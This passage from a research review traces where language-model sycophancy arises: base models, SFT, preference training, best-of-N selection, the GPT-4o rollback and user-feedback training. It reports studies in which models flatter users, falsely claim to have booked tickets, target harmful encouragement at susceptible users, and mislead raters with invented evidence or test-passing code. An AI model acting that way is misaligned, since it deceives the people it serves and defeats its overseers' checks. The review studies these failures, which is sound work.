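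When several causes operate at once, their effects can multiply. Suppose raters' real preferences contribute 0.3 to the reward tilt, errors in the reward model add 0.2, and the starting model agrees with mistaken users 1% of the time. At a pressure of 10, the preferences alone would raise agreement to 17% and the errors alone to 7%, but together they raise it to 60%. Removing either cause would prevent most of the sycophancy, so it can't be divided into a fixed share for each.

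## Whether sycophancy exists before preference training

If raters' comparisons cause sycophancy, models should show little of it before preference optimization. Researchers can check this by asking the same questions of successive checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The first such tests, in 2022 and 2023, gave contradictory results.

### The dispute over base models

Perez and colleagues at Anthropic showed their models a short biography of a user with certain views, followed by a multiple-choice question about politics, philosophy or research on language processing. The larger models, with up to 52 billion parameters, strongly preferred the answer that matched the user's views. Models without RLHF did so about as often as models with it. Perez and colleagues called this worrying but perhaps to be expected, because people on discussion sites often talk to others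 who share their views.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) ran the same questions on Google's PaLM models in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. Among the base models, agreement with the user rose by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters, and by another 10.0% from 62 to 540 billion. Instruction tuning, a form of SFT, then raised the smallest model's agreement by 26.0%. Most of the tuned models correctly rejected the claim that 1 + 1 = 956446, but tended to accept it when the user claimed to agree with it. Wei and colleagues suggest a cause that doesn't involve raters, which is that the tuning data never taught the models to tell a user's opinions from a user's instructions.

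But as Yao and colleagues recount, nostalgebraist tested OpenAI's base models on the language-research questions and found almost no sycophancy. The base model davinci agreed with the user about 54% of the time, where 50% is chance, while text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, agreed about 93% of the time. Changing the scoring rule and the prompt wording made little difference to the base models' results. The type of training didn't fully explain the scores, since text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 had the same type of fine-tuning but agreed 60% and 95% of the time. The dispute remained open because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had trained their base models on different text that outsiders couldn't compare.

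### How a user's claim affects a base model

Newer evidence on base models is also divided. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the base and finished versions of five models. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with misleading cues, such as a user's suggestion, an irrelevant fact or a fabricated earlier answer. They counted how often a model that had been right without the cue switched to the answer the cue favored. Four of the five base models switched on only 0.2 to 4% as many items as their finished versions.

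Those percentages are ratios of counts, and they exaggerate the difference because the base models started with far fewer correct answers. The last two columns below use the published counts for the one cue in which a user suggests an answer. They show how often a model took the suggestion, out of the cases where it either did so or kept its correct answer.

| Model | Switches, all cues (base) | Switches, all cues (finished) | Took the user's suggestion (base) | Took the user's suggestion (finished) |
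|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 5,953 | 0.5% | 34% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | 5,222 | 2% | 14% |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | 5,626 | 8% | 37% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | 7,146 | 7% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,580 | 3,677 | 25% | 13% |

For Mistral, the 59-fold difference in counts shrinks to roughly fourfold in rates. The base models still took the suggestion less often in every family except Qwen.

Yao and colleagues tested four of these five families with a similar sentence, "I think the answer is B," and got a different result. The claim moved every base model toward the named answer, but the finished models often switched less than their base models did. This is because later training made models hold their answers much more firmly, multiplying the typical lead described earlier by between 2 and 20. Suppose a base model has a lead of 1 and a claim pushes it by 1.5, so it switches. If training raises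 the lead to 6 and the push to 3, the model keeps its answer even though the push has doubled.

This explains why a low switching rate can hide deference, but not why Gupta and colleagues saw so little switching in base models. The prompt format may be responsible. They gave base models the same prompts as the finished models, and the base models had only about an eighth to a third as many usable items as the finished models. A model that was confused by the format and always answered "A" would be right whenever A was correct, and no cue would change its answer. We can't tell from the published counts how often this happened.

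Yao and colleagues also varied who made the claim. Base models already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is nearly always wrong, and more to a user who insists than to one who is unsure. Across ten such comparisons, the difference went in the same direction in the base and finished versions in 196 of 200 cases. This deference therefore can't start with preference training.

Much of the effect, however, has little to do with respect for the speaker. Merely mentioning an option ("One of the listed options is B") had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement of it. Base models may partly be repeating a letter they have just read. In these models, a professor's or user's opinion raised the odds of the named answer by a further factor of about 3 over a bare mention. In the finished versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, that factor was between 7 and 55, while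 the Llama models changed little. So in three of the four families, later training greatly strengthened a modest deference that was already present after pretraining.

### What appears during supervised fine-tuning

Base models are much less likely to abandon a correct answer when the user merely objects. The three base models that Yao and colleagues could measure mostly kept their correct answers when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The researchers sorted each model's answers into five groups by how firmly the model held them, and the base models abandoned at most 20% in nearly every group. Released models abandoned more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest.

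This capitulation was already present after SFT. In the Tülu 3 family, the SFT checkpoint capitulated most, and DPO reduced the capitulation. OLMo 2 capitulated more after each stage. Gupta and colleagues also examined OLMo 2 stage by stage and found that the largest change came during SFT, when the share of known answers that the model gave up for the cue's answer rose from 5.3% to 57.7%.

Objections that name another answer change models' answers much more often. Finished models followed "I think the answer is B" on 12 to 52% of the items they knew when it came before the question, and on 61 to 100% when it came as a reply to their answer. Llama's base model also gave way about half the time in conversation, whether or not its answer was firm. So base models can yield to a user who disagrees, but seemingly only when the user names another answer.

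Yang and colleagues used three tests to follow three open models through training. In the first, GPT-5.5 wrote rebuttals to correct answers about math and medicine. Some rebuttals included false arguments or citations. The score was how often the model being trained switched to a wrong answer. The second test used the opinion questions from Perez and colleagues, and the third measured social sycophancy in advice.

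| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued rebuttals | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
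| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

After SFT, every model already scored at least 92% as high as it did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average.

The 92% figure understates how much preference training mattered in some cases. The base models already scored above 70% on the opinion test, where a model that ignored the user would score about 50%. Tülu 3 gained 12.7 points during SFT and 7.2 during DPO, so DPO accounted for more than a third of the increase over those two stages.

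The advice results point more clearly to SFT. Scores rose by 27 to 35 points at that stage, mainly because models validated users more and gave them less direct guidance. Imitating an assistant's answers would teach this style directly. Even the base models often accepted the user's framing of a problem.

Base models agree with opinions, as simulator theory predicts for models trained on text in which like-minded people talk. The jump in social sycophancy at SFT fits both the explanation that models copy other assistants and the explanation that they learn an agreeable character. If raters' comparisons were the main cause, the largest increases should have come later, during preference training.

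### How much a model yields, and on which questions

Two models can give in equally often but on different questions. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) measured how often models gave in and on which questions, across 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages, including 504 from the middle of pretraining.

Their main test used short first-person accounts, such as one from someone who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, calling the act "wrong" in one version and "acceptable" in the other, so that every checkpoint started from the same verdicts. The user then stated an opinion, challenged the verdict without offering another, or made an irrelevant remark.

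The irrelevant remark controls for changes the model makes without pressure. At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo 3 7B dropped the planted verdict 46% of the time after such a remark. A test without this control would count some of those changes as capitulation. Huang and Cai subtract this baseline and report only the additional changes that the user's pressure causes.

On this measure, OLMo 3's capitulation to an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps of mid-training, a late phase of pretraining, when instruction data entered the training text. Apertus v1 8B stayed between 8 and 26 points through pretraining, then rose from 10 to 27 during supervised fine-tuning. K2-Horizon 3.7B capitulated from its first available checkpoint. Across 29 lineages, capitulation typically changed by 11 points between the base and released models, rising in some lineages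 and falling in others.

Huang and Cai tested how well an earlier checkpoint predicts which questions the released model will yield on under pressure. Their score measures how much the checkpoint's own reactions to pressure add to a prediction based on its unpressured answers, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything left to predict). For Tülu 3 8B, the score was 0.03 for the base model, 0.44 after SFT and 0.85 after DPO. Another assistant built from the same base scored only 0.19.

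With the peanut story, two assistants trained from the same Llama base reacted very differently when the user disagreed. Hermes 3's probability of abandoning its verdict rose from 12% to 94%, while that of Meta's own assistant rose from 49% to 60%.

Preference training can therefore change which questions a model gives in to the user on while leaving its average sycophancy almost unchanged. The influence of preference training varies, though. In the Think version of OLMo 3 7B, which was trained to reason at length, the score was already 0.92 after SFT and 0.93 after DPO.

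The planted verdicts also limit what the test shows about sycophancy. Because the researchers planted both verdicts, some changes correct a mistake, and a model may be right to abandon a verdict it would never have given.

### Why studies of the same models disagree

Blank and colleagues found that OLMo 3's capitulation grew mainly during direct preference optimization (DPO), but Yang and colleagues concluded that preference training plays a secondary role. Both groups tested OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B before and after DPO. The first row below comes from Blank and colleagues, and the rest come from Yang and colleagues.

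| Test | OLMo 3, before and after DPO | Tülu 3, before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges that name no alternative | 12% → 32% | 11% → 7% |
| Argued rebuttals | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Opinions | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Advice | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Both groups found that DPO made OLMo 3 give in more when the user disputed an answer, and made Tülu 3 give in less. They disagree about how much DPO matters. OLMo 3's score after SFT was 38% of its score after DPO in the first row and 95% in the second.

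The wording of the pressure explains much of this difference. A bare challenge gives the model no reason to change its answer, and after SFT, OLMo 3 seldom did. Argued rebuttals give false reasons, and the model already yielded to most of them, which left less room for an increase. But the limited room can't explain the whole difference, because DPO multiplied the odds of yielding to a bare challenge by about 3.5. The same multiplier would have raised the score for argued rebuttals from 60.5% to 84%, but Yang and colleagues measured 63.8%. DPO seems to have changed how OLMo 3 reacts to bare challenges in particular.

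The source of the challenged answer also matters. Blank and colleagues used questions that every model in their study answered correctly. Yang and colleagues challenged each checkpoint on the questions it got right, so a checkpoint that answers more hard questions correctly may be challenged on answers it gave with less confidence. Huang and Cai avoid this problem by planting the answer, but it may not be one the model would have given itself.

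Whether instruction tuning increases capitulation can depend on the subject matter. Huang and Cai found that the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 3 7B capitulated less than its base model on moral accounts but more on factual claims, where the effect of an opposing opinion rose from 39 to 50 points.

Finally, the studies differ in what they count as deference. If a claim moved a model a long way without changing its answer, Yao and colleagues would call the model deferential, while Gupta and colleagues would say it had resisted.

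### Preference training without human raters

Yang and colleagues argue that human preferences may be less responsible for sycophancy than developers' choices of training data. Their experiment can't establish this, because the preference labels for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 came mostly from AI judges or a rule favoring the larger model, not from people. They found that preference optimization with these data adds little sycophancy, but human raters might have rewarded agreement more or less strongly.

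Sycophancy found after supervised fine-tuning could still come from human raters, since their preferences may have shaped the assistants that wrote much of the fine-tuning data.

Unlike some newer experiments, the one by Perez and colleagues followed models through training on human judgments (RLHF). They found that models agreed with users' opinions at similar rates after different amounts of RLHF. Wei and colleagues summarize the same work as showing that RLHF did not reduce sycophancy and sometimes increased it. Neither description suggests that human approval created the behavior, but the experiment tested only opinions, on which base models already agreed with users.

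OLMo 3's largest increase on the opinion test came after preference training ended. Its agreement rose 11.7 points, from 81.8% to 93.5%, during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, compared with 8.0 points in SFT and 2.2 in DPO. If a program checked every answer at that stage, raters' preferences can't have caused the increase. Tülu 3 gained only 1.5 points at the same stage, so verifiable rewards don't always produce a large increase.

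The increase may have occurred because OLMo 3 got better at inferring users' opinions, not because it became more inclined to agree with them. The model has to work out from a biography which answer a user would choose, and training on reasoning could improve its ability to do this. Wei and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why larger models agree more.

Another possibility is that the set of counted answers changed. Yang and colleagues left out responses that took no clear side, so the score could rise if the model began to take sides on questions where it had previously hedged. Researchers could test the first explanation by asking each checkpoint which answer the user would prefer, then measuring agreement only on questions where it predicted the preference correctly. They could test the second by counting the responses that took no side.

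### Chatbot text in pretraining data

Pretraining data can now include text that AI assistants wrote or selected, so testing a base model may no longer show what a model is like before it learns to be an assistant.

Base models, too, may have learned some of their deference from earlier assistants. Qwen2.5 is the clearest example. Its developers used earlier Qwen assistants to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it, and the resulting base model took users' suggestions more often than the finished version did. Gupta and colleagues think the data may have contributed, though their comparison can't test this. OLMo 3's sycophancy rose suddenly when its mid-training began to include instruction data, which also fits this explanation.

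Chatbot text in the pretraining data is not necessary for sycophancy and does not always produce it. Apertus's pretraining data also included instruction-style text, but its capitulation stayed low until supervised fine-tuning. Anthropic's base models and Google's PaLM, all from 2022, agreed with users' opinions before chatbot conversations had spread widely across the web. Ordinary human text can evidently teach a model to agree with opinions. It is less clear that such text alone would teach a model to abandon a correct answer when someone asks whether it is sure.

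### An experiment that could settle the matter

To separate these causes, researchers would need to pretrain a model on text from before late 2022, or on newer text with assistants' writing removed. They could then make two SFT versions from the same base, one imitating answers written by people and the other imitating a current assistant. Any difference would show what a model learns from another assistant's answers during SFT.

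Next, the researchers would collect pairs of answers from each version and have the same pairs labeled separately by the people who wrote the prompts, by independent people and by an AI judge. A fourth set of labels would be random, to show what the training procedure does when the labels reflect no preference. Prompts, answers and training settings would stay the same, so only the labels could explain a consistent difference between the resulting models.

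If human labels produced more sycophancy than random ones, human approval would itself be a cause. If only the prompt writers' labels did so, self-agreement would be the best explanation. If the labels made little difference but the model that had imitated an assistant was more sycophantic, developers should look first at their SFT data.

The tests would need to include opinions stated before the question, bare objections after the answer, and requests for advice, since these forms can arise at different stages. A neutral follow-up would show how often each model changes its answer without pressure, and recording the lead and the push would distinguish firmness from resistance to the user. The researchers should also repeat each training run several times. Huang and Cai note that their error margins cover variation among test questions but not among training runs, so a small difference between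 two checkpoints could be due to chance in one run.

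## Whether stronger optimization for approval produces more sycophancy

If training on approval causes sycophancy, more of it should produce more sycophancy. Comparing a model before and after preference training is a crude test, because that stage also introduces new prompts and example answers. A cleaner experiment varies only the strength of optimization, by changing the number of drafts in best-of-N, the number of training steps, or the weight on an approval signal. In an early attempt, Perez and colleagues found that models agreed with users' opinions about equally often after different amounts of RLHF.

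The amplification theory predicts that stronger optimization will increase agreement only on prompts where the reward favors it. Where the reward favors correction, stronger optimization should make the model less sycophantic. So if sycophancy stays flat as optimization increases, that doesn't refute the theory. Testing it requires first measuring how much the reward favors agreement over correction.

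### Measuring the tilt before optimizing

Shapira and colleagues did this with questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set. In some prompts the user suggests an answer, for example that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising. In others the user asks whether the model is sure of the answer it just gave. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers under an instruction to support the user's stance and 64 under an instruction to put accuracy first. Three public reward models then scored the answers. All three were trained on human comparisons, and they ranged from 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

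On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The share was slightly larger when the user questioned the model's answer, and it was similar for all three reward models.

The researchers then split the prompts by whether they tilted toward agreement or toward correction, and ran best-of-N on a different model that had gone through SFT but not preference training. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the first group and fell on the second.

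This result shows that a tilt measured on one model's instructed answers predicts how selection will change another model's ordinary answers. A developer could measure this tilt to check a reward model before training an assistant on it. The result doesn't test the best-of-N formula itself, which is mathematically exact.

The 30 to 40% figure is less well supported. An instruction to support the user probably also makes answers more encouraging. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have been scoring that tone, and they did not control for length or sentiment. Some of the prompts also contain no mistake to correct. In one, the user asks for the model's favorite color and guesses blue, and in one of the listed templates the user suggests the correct answer. Human raters did not judge the same answers, so the figure also does not show where the tilt came from. The raters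 who produced the training data may have favored agreement, or the reward models may have learned the raters' preferences inaccurately.

### Why the average can rise or fall

Shapira and colleagues also found that a version of the SFT model further trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the original across the full set of prompts. If most prompts tilt toward correction, optimization might have been expected to reduce sycophancy overall.

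The two findings are compatible. Suppose the reward favors agreement by one point on 35% of prompts and favors correction by one point on the other 65%. The amplification formula then gives these average rates of agreement for three models that start at different levels:

| Pressure k | Starts at 10% | Starts at 30% | Starts at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 1 | 11% | 28% | 51% |
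| 2 | 17% | 30% | 43% |
| 4 | 30% | 34% | 36% |
| 10 | 35% | 35% | 35% |

All three models end at 35%, because under strong optimization a model agrees wherever agreement scores higher and corrects the user everywhere else. The same reward therefore makes a frank model more sycophantic and a very sycophantic model less so. A model that starts at 30% hardly changes on average, although its answers to individual prompts change completely.

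This could explain the increase after reinforcement learning, but so could a different reward. The researchers used an existing public model, and the reward that trained it may not have had the same bias as the three they measured. A single trained checkpoint also reflects only one amount of optimization, so it can't show how sycophancy changes as optimization increases.

### The Claude 2 experiments

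Earlier experiments at Anthropic gave mixed results. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues drew up to 32 answers per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only for helpfulness, and used the preference model from Claude 2's training to choose among them. This preference model was trained on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. The researchers also tracked sycophancy during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2.

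| Form of sycophancy | Larger N | More reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback follows the user's opinion of a text | Rose | Rose |
| The model repeats a user's misattribution of a poem | Fell | Rose |
| Answers move toward the user's suggestion | Fell | No increase reported |

The increase in biased feedback is the most reliable of these results. Papadatos and Freedman later found the same trend using best-of-N sampling with a different reward model and a different assistant.

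The poem result is harder to explain, since optimizing against the same preference model made the error less common with best-of-N and more common with reinforcement learning. Best-of-N selects among answers to the prompt being tested, so the decline means that the highest-scoring answers repeated the error less often. Reinforcement learning used a broad mixture of prompts, so its effect on misattributed poems depended on how the model generalized from them. The model may have learned to go along with users on prompts where doing so raised its score, and then done the same on the poems even though it didn't help there. The starting models also differed, and that alone may explain the discrepancy.

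Sharma and colleagues also tested a modified version of the preference model, in which each conversation began with a short exchange where the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The unmodified model consistently selected more sycophantic answers than the modified one, even for the two forms of sycophancy that fell as N grew. Selecting answers with the unmodified model could therefore reduce sycophancy and still leave more of it than necessary.

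Much stronger selection gave a similar result. The researchers instructed the Claude 1.3 model to agree convincingly with 266 misconceptions and sampled 4,096 answers to each. Best-of-4096 moves a model at most about 7.3 from its starting point in KL divergence, compared with 2.5 for best-of-32. Selection made the answers *less* sycophantic, as expected from the table of average rates for a model that starts near 100%.

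On the hardest misconceptions, however, about 75% of the selected answers were still sycophantic. A selector that always preferred truthful answers would have reduced this to about 25%, the cases in which none of the 4,096 drafts was truthful. In the other three quarters, a truthful draft was available, but the preference model picked one only a third of the time.

### Changing the approval signal itself

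Besides using best-of-N to change how hard they select, developers can keep the training method fixed and change how much approval counts. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with real users of Meta's chatbot, who could mark a message with a heart (a "Love reaction") and did so for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these reactions and added it to their existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each on at least a million user prompts.

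| Weight on the Love reward | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The versions differed only in the weight on the Love reward, so the experiment isolates the effect of user approval well. Replies became more cheerful without getting longer, and the largest gains in reactions came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. At the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. The goodbyes were a side effect of users often giving a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, which had made messages containing "bye" twice as likely to receive one.

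Han and colleagues found that a stronger approval signal made an assistant warmer and less helpful by the standards of trained annotators. They did not measure sycophancy, and a warm answer can be honest, so their result does not show whether the model also endorsed more of its users' mistakes.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured inappropriate agreement in their experiment with an AI judge and value-based rubrics. The gap between models trained to favor the chosen values and models trained to favor the opposite values was 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps, 1.1 after 250, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000. After step 250 it grew by about a quarter of a point per 100 steps, with no sign of leveling off. Amplification predicts a small, steadily accumulating effect like this at low pressure. But the gap had no consistent direction when the values were picked at random, so more training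 increases sycophancy only if the judge's criteria favor it.

Sycophancy also depends on when raters give their approval. In an experiment from *RLHS*, a Llama model advised customers in a marketplace. When raters judged the advice immediately, their satisfaction rose throughout training while the true value to customers fell below zero. The model learned to tell customers what they wanted to hear, for example by falsely claiming that a product had 8K resolution. When raters instead judged the advice after seeing its simulated consequences, the model told customers that the product lacked 8K resolution.

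### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of an assistant becoming sycophantic after a change in its approval signal is the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI rolled out on April 24 and 25, 2025. By Sunday, April 27, the company had concluded that the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

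OpenAI published two explanations within a week. The shorter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, which made answers "overly supportive but disingenuous." It mentions thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a normal part of training. The longer account, from May 2, adds that the update introduced an *additional* reward signal based on those clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data.

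OpenAI knew what it had changed and how the new model behaved. It also knew that its offline evaluations had generally looked good and that none of its deployment tests tracked sycophancy. Its causal explanation is more tentative. Its "early assessment" is that each change may have contributed. It believes the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift. It also reports that the memory feature sometimes makes sycophancy worse, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

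The proposed mechanism is plausible, because a small shift in the weights of two opposed rewards can have a large effect. Suppose the primary reward favors correcting the user by 1 point and the thumbs reward favors agreeing by 3. If the thumbs reward has weight w and the primary reward has the rest, the combined tilt is

3w − (1 − w) = 4w − 1

The tilt changes sign at w = 25%. At a pressure of 10, a model that initially agreed 30% of the time would agree about 5% of the time if w were 20%, and 76% of the time if w were 30%. Two changes that each raised w by a few points could therefore cause a sudden jump in agreement when combined, even if each looked harmless on its own.

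But that explanation would fit almost any mixture of causes. The rollback removed every change at once, so it shows that something in the update was responsible, but not what. Testing every combination of three changes takes eight versions of the model. A smaller test would compare the full update with three versions that each leave out one change. OpenAI's accounts don't describe either test. The company had tested the changes separately before combining them, but without a sycophancy evaluation, those tests couldn't show how much each one contributed. The episode is good evidence that a commercial assistant can become much more sycophantic in a single update, but only weak evidence that thumbs-up data caused it.

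### When only a few users reward it

An average over users can also hide a strong effect. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They used KTO, a relative of DPO that needs only individual examples labeled good or bad, not pairs, and alternated conversation and training until the ratings stopped improving.

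The model almost always behaved well at first, but within a few rounds it learned to encourage users who wanted approval for drug use or violence. It also falsely told customers that it had booked their tickets, and came to agree with even extreme political views. Gemma models with up to 27 billion parameters changed in similar ways.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then reduced the share of users who rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% did, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. These users' descriptions implied that they were gullible, but the effect persisted when the researchers removed that hint.

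If such a model encouraged 90% of the susceptible users and nobody else, its overall rate of harmful encouragement would be only 1.8%, which standard tests would probably miss. Scores on the sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues often barely changed even when every simulated user had rewarded bad behavior, and they showed no difference when only 2% had.

Amplification explains this pattern well, because the prompt describes the user and encouragement earns a higher reward only for some descriptions. Repeated rounds can also make harmful answers common even if they start out rare. If each round multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by five, a model that gave harmful answers 0.1% of the time would give them 38% of the time after four rounds and 76% after five.

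Williams and colleagues diluted the training data by replacing up to 75% of it with ordinary safety data. This improved the model's benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior. Using an AI judge to filter out bad conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about tickets, but the model then learned to talk customers out of booking.

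The main weakness is that the researchers instructed the simulated users to reward harm. The experiment therefore shows what training can do with such feedback, but not how many real users would give it. This kind of targeting also requires information about the rater. Assistants usually know nothing about a paid rater unless the rater also wrote the conversation, as in Anthropic's early labeling.

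### Curves that would separate amplification from over-optimization

Most of these results fit amplification at least as well as over-optimization. Williams and colleagues trained directly on the ratings, so errors in a learned reward model can't have caused the behavior. In the marketplace experiment, satisfaction kept rising while customers did worse, so the model was giving raters what they approved of at the time. Users who tried the GPT-4o update before its release also seemed to like it.

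The repeated goodbyes in Meta's experiment are the clearest sign of over-optimization, because the model had learned a habit that merely accompanied approval. But real Love reactions were still rising at the highest weight, so the experiment had not reached the point where further optimization reduces real approval. None of these studies shows sycophancy beginning only after that point.

A better test would start by plotting the log-odds of agreement against optimization pressure for each prompt. If agreement has the same reward advantage over every correction, amplification predicts a straight line. If the reward model greatly overrates a few flattering answers, the curve should stay flat or dip at first, then rise sharply.

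The shape alone can't distinguish the two explanations, because raters might truly love those few answers. Researchers would also need to ask new raters, at each level of optimization pressure, whether they prefer the optimized answers to the original ones. If optimization amplifies a real preference, approval should rise with sycophancy, whereas over-optimization should make approval peak and then fall as sycophancy rises sharply.

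Training the reward model on ten times as many comparisons from the same kind of raters should also delay or remove an upturn in sycophancy caused by the reward model's errors, but it should barely shift one caused by the raters' own preferences.

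## Whether raters are agreeing, flattered or fooled

When raters choose answers that agree with a mistaken user, they may share the mistake, prefer answers that support the user, or be unable to tell which answer is true. Their choices alone don't show which cause is at work, but a remedy for one may do nothing about another. For example, new raters won't help if nobody can check the answers, nor will a search tool if raters just like supportive answers.

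### What predicts a rater's choice

Sharma and colleagues looked for the reasons in existing comparisons. They took 15,000 random pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features. For each feature, GPT-4 chose the response that was more truthful, say, or more empathetic, or declared a tie. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression:

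P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φᵢ is +1 if response A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they tie, and αᵢ is that feature's weight in the regression. The regression predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out data, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences had one of the largest weights in the regression. It stayed near the top when the researchers repeated the fit on six subsets of the data and when they left out other features one at a time, although authoritativeness sometimes ranked higher. No feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points.

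A rise from 50% to 56% corresponds to a reward difference of 0.24, about half that of the earlier 62% example. By the amplification formula, a pressure of 10 would take a model from 30% agreement to 83% if nothing offset it. But truthfulness also had a positive weight, so when an answer endorses a mistake, the loss on truthfulness offsets the gain on agreement. The regression therefore shows that raters liked agreement when all else was equal, but it doesn't show that they preferred false agreement to a correction.

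It also does little to explain why the raters liked agreement. Empathy, friendliness and politeness were separate features, so the weight on agreement doesn't just reflect a liking for good manners. But the data don't include what the raters believed or whether they could check the answers. The agreement feature also covers legitimate preferences, such as a vegetarian's wish for a meatless recipe.

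### When the misconception gets harder

In a second test, Sharma and colleagues used the 266 misconceptions from their best-of-4096 experiment. A user states a misconception, for example that the sun looks yellow from space, and asks what the assistant thinks. The sycophantic answer is that the sun looks white in photographs only because NASA's cameras have special filters. The correction is that the sun is white and looks yellow from the ground because the atmosphere scatters blue light.

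The researchers sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty based on the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. The claim that climate change is a hoax was in the easiest level, and the claim that all continuous functions are differentiable was two levels harder.

Five crowdworkers judged each pair of answers. None of them was the user in the prompt, and none had internet access. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The preference model used to train Claude 2 also usually scored the corrections higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

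The preference model chose the sycophantic answer 95% of the time when the correction gave no explanation ("Actually, that doesn't seem right to me"). Some of the apparent preference for agreement may therefore be a preference for explanations.

The crowdworkers were not the users, so they can't have been enjoying support for their own views. They might have preferred the kinder reply to a stranger, but it is unclear why that preference would grow with difficulty. The trend could arise because raters couldn't tell which answer was true, or because they shared the misconceptions, since many people probably believe a claim that Claude 2 rates as plausible.

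Suppose the sycophantic answer wins 40% of comparisons on a hard misconception. Every rater might be close to guessing. Alternatively, three in eight raters might hold the misconception and choose the sycophantic answer 90% of the time, while the rest choose the correction 90% of the time. Both cases produce the same win rate, and only asking the raters what they believed would distinguish them.

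The test also lacks a neutral version of each question. If raters would have chosen the same false answer when the user had stated no view, they were persuaded by the answer itself rather than favoring agreement. This is a real possibility because the researchers picked each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096 drafts.

### Raters with a reason to be right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) comes closest to isolating raters' inability to check a model's output. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct, and could see the passage and the model's argument. Ten students had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

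The raters didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. The researchers used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena and one on judgments of similar arguments.

| Task | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
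| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training rarely made the models' answers more correct, though raters approved of them more. The reading model became better at inventing or cherry-picking evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong choice. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests that raters tend to write. Raters put in at least as much effort as before.

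This is persuasive error rather than sycophancy, because no user stated a view for the models to agree with. Raters had a financial reason to be right and little reason to hold beliefs about an unfamiliar passage, so neither pleasure nor shared belief explains their mistakes. The experiment supports the first step of the account that Lang and colleagues formalized, in which training exploits what raters can't see. It doesn't test the second, in which a user's stated view makes an answer look more likely to be true.

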